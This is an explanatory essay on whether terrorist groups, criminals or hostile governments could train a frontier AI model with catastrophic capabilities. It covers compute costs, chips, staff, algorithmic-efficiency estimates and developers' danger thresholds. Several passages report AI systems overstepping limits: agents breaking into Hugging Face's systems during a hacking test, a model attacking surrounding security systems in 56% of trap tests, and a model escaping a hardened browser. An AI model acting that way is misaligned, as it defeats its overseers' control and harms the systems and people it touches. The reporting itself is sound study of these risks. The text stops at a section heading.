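# Who could train an AI model with catastrophic capabilities, and whether governments would want one to exist

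## What the question asks, and what training a frontier model involves

AI governance is the field that studies how states, companies and international bodies direct the development of artificial intelligence (AI). One of its questions is whether a terrorist group, a criminal organisation or a hostile government could train a highly dangerous AI model. The question concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. They include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, which write text and computer code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Proposals to slow, license or forbid the most capable frontier models commonly meet one objection.

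The simplest form of the objection is that if we do not build it, someone worse will. On this view, a country or company that holds back gives up the benefits and any head start in defence, and someone with fewer scruples builds the dangerous model anyway. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, makes a related but milder argument. It expects better training methods to give many more actors the capabilities that only a few developers have now, and it sees some value in responsible developers getting there first, because they can work out safety practices and defences before the capabilities spread. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for dangerous models, also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

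One reply divides "someone worse" into non-state groups and governments. According to this reply, non-state groups lack the means to train such a model, and hostile governments that have the means would not want it to exist because it would threaten them as well. The first claim depends on money, chips, electricity, skilled people and time, which an outsider can at least estimate. The second is about motives, and the evidence for it is what governments say and do. Either claim could be false while the other is true. If groups cannot train the model but a hostile state would gladly do so, the objection still applies to that state.

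### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are built with deep learning, a method in which software learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm measures the network's errors on the examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The finished weights are a long list of numbers, and anyone who has that list and enough hardware can run the model.

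Pretraining is the largest part of this work. Developers collect text, images and other data from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has a great deal of general knowledge but needs refining to become a useful product.

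In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct or a program works. Post-training takes much skilled labour. It used to add only modestly to the computing needed to train a model, but it has since grown. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each answer. By August 2026, OpenAI had a reinforcement-learning run large enough to pause and restart as a separate project.

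The usual yardstick for all this is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A count of FLOP resembles the distance that a car has travelled, while a chip's rating in FLOP per second resembles the car's speed. The total is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of running

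To illustrate with round figures, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Half as many chips would need 200 days, so a developer can to some extent make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. But the frontier advances in the meantime. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to figures in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

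Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, not the test runs before it or the post-training after it. A newcomer would therefore need more compute than these estimates suggest. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader measure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

More compute predictably lowers a model's prediction error, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that the underlying ability jumps. The law journal article therefore treats compute as a way to pick out models for closer inspection, and warns against using it to measure how much harm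 a model could do.

Running a finished model, which developers call inference, takes far fewer resources than training one. A service with hundreds of millions of users may eventually use more compute for inference than for training, but a group that wants a model for its own purposes has far fewer users to serve. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168 in usage. That figure covers only running the trained model, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

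Developers also decide who gets the weights. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls or approves. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and so can obtain a model without training one.

### Three kinds of catastrophic capability

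A catastrophic capability is the ability to cause, or help cause, harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, named three kinds that are still central to the debate: conducting powerful offensive cyber operations, helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception. Developers have focused their thresholds for weapons capabilities on chemical and biological weapons.

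A threshold in this sense is a developer's written description of an ability, set in advance and tied to a duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as if-then: if a model exceeds a certain level, the company must add stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and against theft of the weights.

Critical is the highest level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical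 in *Path to Astra* (2026), its first designation at that level, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that material from the test had reached the model during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only that summer. While working on these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running it.

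Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not crossed CB-2. In its summary for a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons, and it applies the safeguards as a precaution. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 on new weapons found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers by relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-specialists missed.

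Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Developers have no label for it as clear as Critical or CB-1, but OpenAI lists unauthorised action by the model, alongside misuse by people, as a route to severe cyber harm. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity testing.

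This kind of harm can occur without a malicious user, and it can occur during development, before anyone outside the developer has access to the model. A government that trained such a model for its own use would face the same risk.

Developers also track how well AI systems can speed up AI research, since this ability could make later models arrive faster than anyone can check them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company's safety documentation, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model High in self-improvement and says it is the first at that level that OpenAI has offered to outsiders. Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 below its corresponding threshold. The model scored 55.8% on real engineering problems from the company's own work, while Anthropic would expect 85% from a model that could substitute for its research staff.

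### How much a threshold establishes

When a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has judged that the model can do tasks of a certain kind given the right tools and access. This judgement concerns the model's weights, not what a customer can get the model to do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but different limits on what it will answer and who may use it. On one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Anyone who got hold of the weights would not be bound by the developer's rules on access.

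The Critical rating covers a wide range of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both hold it, but on one internal test the newer model gained control of the target software in 53.5% of attempts and the older in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). No model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved, so the rating does not mean that a model can break into every system. AISI's simulated network had no cloud services, no real users and no security staff on watch, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. AISI nevertheless thinks that its results understate what the models can do, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes that the test network was better protected than many real company networks. The evidence for a serious cyber capability is therefore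 strong, but it is still unclear how often attacks would succeed against defenders who respond.

The evidence for the biological ratings is weaker. Nobody can test a model's ability to help make a weapon by making the weapon, so developers rely on question sets, expert probing and trials with volunteers, which test only parts of the task. A person with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model below a threshold is not necessarily harmless. Anthropic concluded in its *Claude Fable 5* safety card that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

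The companies also write the definitions and can change them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, so ratings from different points in the year may not be directly comparable.

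### Making, obtaining, owning and wishing

Arguments about dangerous models often confuse training a model with obtaining one. Training a model means producing its weights from data, which takes chips, staff and months of work. Obtaining a model means getting the use of weights that someone else produced, which requires far fewer resources. A group that could never train a frontier model might therefore still obtain one.

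The last distinction is between wanting to own a powerful model and wanting such a model to exist at all. Suppose a government would most like to be the only owner, would next prefer that nobody had the model, then that everybody did, and would least like only its rivals to have it. This government will start its own programme as soon as it suspects that its rivals have one. It would also gain from a ban it could trust, because it would rather nobody had the model than everybody. Spending on sovereign AI, a state's programme to have models or computing capacity under its own control, is therefore evidence that the state wants to own a model, but only weak evidence that it wants a catastrophic model to exist. The example also exposes a gap in the reply to the objection, because a state may build a model that it wishes nobody had.

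The word "non-state" also needs defining, because companies are non-state organisations and they trained today's leading models. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly survey of AI news, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Google's Neon as the newest of these in mid-November 2026. The claim that non-state groups cannot train a frontier model would therefore be false if it covered companies. These firms operate in public, buy their chips and power on the open market, and answer to governments that can inspect, fine or close them. The dispute is instead about groups outside any government's control, which would have to assemble the same resources without a state's permission or protection.

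Four views compete over the two halves of the reply:

- Only a few developers in two countries, the United States and China, can train a frontier model, and the rising price of staying at the frontier will keep everyone else out.
- Falling costs will bring a model of any given capability within reach of many more actors, so that today's barriers only buy time.
- Governments would want a model with catastrophic capabilities, because it promises military and economic power that they cannot afford to leave to others.
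- Rival governments would themselves be threatened by such a model, whoever built it, and so have reason to prevent its existence.

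## The view that only a few developers in two countries can do it

On this view, almost nobody can train a frontier model, because the resources needed are very large and keep growing. Belfield (2024) gave an early version of the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wrote that no academic group, open-source group or start-up can raise enough money, so rules for frontier training need to reach only the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply similar reasoning to governments in *Sovereign by necessity?* and conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on the way to training frontier models independently.

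Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. The November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training is growing about 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly because chip performance per dollar is improving, by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute would raise the cost about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

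Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied a longer period in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* and found slower growth. They estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At 3.5-fold a year, it would cost nearly $5 billion. The trend therefore supports "over a billion" but not a precise cost.

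### Chips, buildings and power

Training at this scale needs processors designed for AI, and few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinates limits on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Even China is short of AI chips, because American export controls limit what its developers can buy and its own industry lags. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, its American competitor. By 2028 that figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The United States also depends on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point to factories in Taiwan and to foreign makers of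 lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips.

The chips then have to be housed in a data centre. The largest one known for AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta is building a site, Hyperion, that should have more than twice as much by January 2028.

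A data centre that draws a gigawatt costs nearly $40 billion. A much smaller cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who take these figures partly from a consultancy. Epoch AI compares a gigawatt to the demand of roughly a million American homes, so the smaller cluster would use about as much electricity as 130,000 to 180,000 homes.

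Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a model, but they add that it can still delay a project, since a developer has to find a site with enough power and get permission to use it. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that, over the period it covers, the power needs of the leading machines doubled every 13 months and their hardware cost doubled every year. Private companies also overtook governments and universities, and now own most of these machines.

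### Staff, data and experiments

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost, including staff and experiments, of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total and research staff 29% to 49%. Much of the staff cost was company stock. Without it, the staff share falls to between a fifth and a third.

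OpenAI credited 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, and Google credited 941 for Gemini Ultra. These lists overstate the size of the teams, because many contributors spent only part of their time on the model. Cottier and colleagues assume that a typical GPT-4 contributor spent about a fifth of full-time hours on it, which suggests the equivalent of several dozen full-time people. A rich newcomer could pay that many salaries but would have difficulty finding people who already know how to run training at this scale. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that money alone does not buy the know-how the leading companies have built up.

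Those companies also pay researchers more than the developers trailing them do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living.

The cost of acquiring data is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues leave it out, so their totals are too low in that respect. Developers can collect much of the text for pretraining from the internet, but reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are tasks paired with a way of scoring the result. Epoch AI expects that developers with less compute will have to set up these environments and run the training themselves, even if they can also train their models on a stronger model's outputs.

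Reinforcement learning also uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining, because the model has to generate attempts before the training process can score them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. On these figures, an operation in reinforcement learning costs roughly twice as much as one in pretraining. A shift towards post-training can therefore raise a developer's costs even if its total FLOP stays the same.

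Most research computing never goes into a released model. Developers use it to try ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data, and train models that they later abandon. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

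The estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is smaller than the gap in dollars. Still, the same pattern appears at three companies with very different budgets. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that the total computing for a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The newer figures imply multiples of about 4 to 10, partly because they cover all the work of a company's researchers, not just their work on one model.

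### Time, and whether ingenuity can replace compute

A newcomer also has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. Suppose it starts building a gigawatt site today, finishes in two years and trains a model for three months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier models will by then use almost 40 times as much as they do today. The newcomer would have to plan from the start for a model far larger than any that exists now, and raise the money for it before it had anything to sell.

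Better methods might make up for some of the shortage. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. It might, because scarcity pushes smaller developers to find efficient methods and take risks that would be too expensive in a huge training run. They can also copy the leaders' work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, several competitors released similar models within months.

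But the leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods. The leaders also have more compute for testing ideas, and some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger runs. A follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. Epoch AI concludes that a developer probably cannot fully close a tenfold gap, though it calls the evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough.

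Chinese developers are a partial exception. They have had far less compute than the American leaders, but by Epoch AI's measure their models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the gap in compute not having widened much either. This supports the view that only a few developers in two countries can reach the frontier, but it also shows that developers can get fairly close with much less compute.

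### The price of one training run

The cost of a training run depends on how the developer pays for its chips. Cottier and colleagues mainly use the amortised cost, which counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of it. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is an amortised cost, whereas buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. A company that will reuse its chips can spread that expense over many projects, but a group that has to buy them for a single model needs the larger sum at the start. Renting chips from a cloud provider costs, on average, about twice the amortised cost.

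Grok 4, a model that SpaceXAI released in 2025 under its earlier name, xAI, provides a worked example. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run it knows of. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours

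347 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $700 million

The run takes about 145 days with 100,000 chips and about 40 years with 1,000. The calculation assumes that no chips fail, all stages of training run at the same efficiency, and the developer gets everything right the first time.

Denain and Wu use less favourable efficiencies, because they study companies that train on the H800. Nvidia's H800 has the same maximum speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. They assume a rent of between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Applied to a run the size of Grok 4's, their ranges for pretraining give the following results:

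| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% of maximum speed, $2.00 an hour | 347 million | $0.7 billion | 145 days |
| 35% of maximum speed, $1.50 an hour | 401 million | $0.6 billion | 167 days |
| 15% of maximum speed, $3.00 an hour | 936 million | $2.8 billion | 390 days |

Newer chips lower the price. Nvidia's Blackwell generation now accounts for most new spending on AI chips, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys roughly twice the performance it did in mid-2024. If rental prices have fallen to match, the $700 million run would now cost about $350 million. Colossus 2 could finish it in about 10 days if it used all its capacity.

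Apparently no one has published an estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. If training compute grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $3.5 billion at the original $2 rate. But a new model does not always take more compute than the one before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even as its yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

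### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of a whole programme

The best-known challenge to these figures came from DeepSeek. In its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, the company reported that the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s and cost $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour. Many commentators took this to mean that a small company had matched the American leaders for less than $6 million.

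DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips over its history. That sum is not the cost of V3 either, because the company also used the chips for other models and for serving customers. The first figure covers only the final training, while the second indicates what an organisation had to own before it could do that training.

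The shares that Denain and Wu found at other companies suggest a figure in between. If V3's final run used 9.6% to 22.6% of the research computing behind the model, that computing cost about $25 million to $58 million in total, excluding salaries. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published DeepSeek's actual share.

V3 was also much smaller than the frontier models of 2025. Its 2.788 million chip-hours are less than a hundredth of the 347 million in the Grok 4 example. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated but accepts that the model was efficient. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with an established stock of chips could come close to the leaders on some tests with much less compute, but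 not that a newcomer could do the same for $6 million.

Company budgets give a better idea of what it takes to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. In a single quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These sums include the cost of serving customers. Investors and customers also cover the leaders' research costs, which a terrorist or criminal group would have to pay from its own funds.

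### Where the computing power is

Supporters of this view often cite two figures on concentration. One is that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with this figure. It comes from Epoch AI, which found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%.

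The figure is well over a year old, and Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. It has since stopped maintaining the database. Epoch AI believed that the overall distribution was still broadly representative, and the lead is large enough that it could remain even after correcting substantial errors. The exact percentage is less certain, particularly because secretive owners are most likely to be missing from a public count.

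The other figure, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite from CNAS, is that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the two countries. In its August 2026 update, CNAS makes the slightly weaker claim that companies there have developed "virtually all" of them. The ranking is LMArena's leaderboard, where members of the public compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A high rank shows that a model is popular and generally capable, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

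A country's share of computing power is also a poor guide to who can use it. Companies rent chips across borders, and many owners of large clusters do not train frontier models. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025 and estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Some other organisations may therefore have enough chips for a large training run, but they would have to take those chips from other work and find the staff and methods to use them.

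### The cost of the frontier and the cost of danger

The evidence makes a strong case that very few organisations can train a model that matches the best of 2026, but the case depends on conditions that could change. According to Belfield, more compute might stop producing better models, developers might fail to concentrate enough electricity in one place, training methods might become much more efficient, or developers might learn to spread a run across many distant sites. Growth in frontier training compute might also slow for lack of money and chips, which would make it easier for others to catch up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute has grown, and Epoch AI notes that yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

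A more basic weakness is that the view is based on the cost of being at the frontier, when a debate about catastrophe should consider the cost of reaching a dangerous capability. The cost of being at the frontier rises whenever the leading developers spend more, but a dangerous capability is a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, does not depend on what rival models can do. Once one developer has built a model at that level, others know it is possible and have some idea how to do it, and better chips and methods make another cheaper to build.

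Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model. This matters little to their argument, which is about whether countries can keep up with the leaders, but it matters much more for catastrophic risk. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. OpenAI spent $5 billion on it in 2024, more than 20 times either sum. If a model becomes dangerous well below the frontier, budgets like those of MiniMax and Z.ai are a better guide to who could build one than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

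## The view that falling costs will bring it within reach of many

Training a model to any fixed standard gets cheaper over time, even though the best model costs more to train every year. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. People who expect dangerous models to spread think that the cost of training a model with catastrophic capabilities will fall in the same way. High costs would then keep others out only until a smaller company, a poorer state or eventually a criminal group could afford to train such a model.

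*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, takes this view furthest. Rules based on training compute work only while dangerous models need a lot of it. As methods improve, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold at which they inspect a training run, and developers can train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough, such rules would probably be unworkable.

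### From dollars to abilities

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations *b* the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, then determines how well the finished model performs, *p*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

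Performance here means a direct measure such as prediction error, not a practical capability such as programming.

Training an AI model gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Methods improved faster, at least in image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

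These improvements make a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a better model, which helps the richest developers too (the performance effect). Both effects come from a single shift in the curve of performance against spending, which moves left and therefore also up.

Pilz and his co-authors illustrate this with three groups whose budgets stay constant: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. At the start, none of them can train a model with some dangerous capability X. After the first round of improvements, only the large investors can. After another round the companies can too, but by then the large investors have reached a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually even the individuals and academics can train a model with X.

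The largest investors therefore usually encounter a new danger first, but Pilz and colleagues note that some dangerous capabilities may arise in specialised models that need little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Leading developers may also fail to notice what their own model can do until many people are using it.

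In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leaders' discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread the critical period. Leaders can use it to warn governments, share their test results, tighten security around the weights and build defences, for instance by searching widely used software for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments have only a few companies to oversee during this time, and they can try to lengthen it by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute.

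The length of the period depends on how much the first model cost, how much the next group can spend, and how fast the price falls:

years = ln(cost of the first model ÷ budget of the next group) ÷ ln(yearly factor by which the cost falls)

In practice, leaders' budgets change. A leader that spends more reaches X earlier, while it is still very expensive, so its critical period is longer. Keeping methods secret lengthens the period further, but publishing the weights ends it immediately.

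### How fast the price falls

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measures progress as the fall in the model size and amount of data needed for the same performance. In its sample of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed fell to about a third each year. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models existed, so its estimate is better treated as a historical rate than a current one.

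Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale and assumed that, for a fixed training recipe,

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of *k* is based on only 12 models and varies between generations. Using the Llama 2 value, compute needs fell by a factor of 4 a year, and using the Llama 3.1 value, by a factor of 20.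 The full range is 1 to 50.

Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed this question more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He estimated how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and scored them on a published index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, he tracked the smallest amount of compute used to reach it so far and fitted a line to the decline. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

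The median of 16 is more reliable than the average, because the declines at individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and such extremes pull up an average much more than a median. The steepest decline began with Grok 3, which SpaceXAI had trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model at the same level that is thought to have used far less, so the calculated decline was much faster than the real improvement in training efficiency. When a critic objected to the influence of Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16.

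Scher also compared two Chinese models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year, though he had chosen two models that were both unusually efficient for their time. The newer model also cost more to run because it produced much longer answers, which in effect replaced some training compute with compute at the time of use.

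Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had been distilled this way, because they wanted to measure only the effect of the final training run. Scher included them, reasoning that a real follower would use whatever help was available. Scher's choice is better for predicting who else could build a dangerous model, provided that the leaders do not cut off access to their models' outputs.

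Anson Ho reviewed these studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated the rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers seldom publish their training compute, tests go out of date within a year or two, and some models do better on tests than in real use. None of the estimates fully captures gains in post-training.

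Other work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of the three is based on the price of running models rather than training them. The price of running a model with a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but this is partly because developers use extra compute to train small models that are cheap to run.

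AI systems that do research might make training costs fall faster. *Q* (2026), a note on the pace of discovery by the AI evaluation group METR, looks for signs of this in public records of how efficiently people can train two small models. AI systems had contributed to both sets of records, but METR found no appreciable acceleration and considers this somewhat puzzling.

### From $500 million to $5 million

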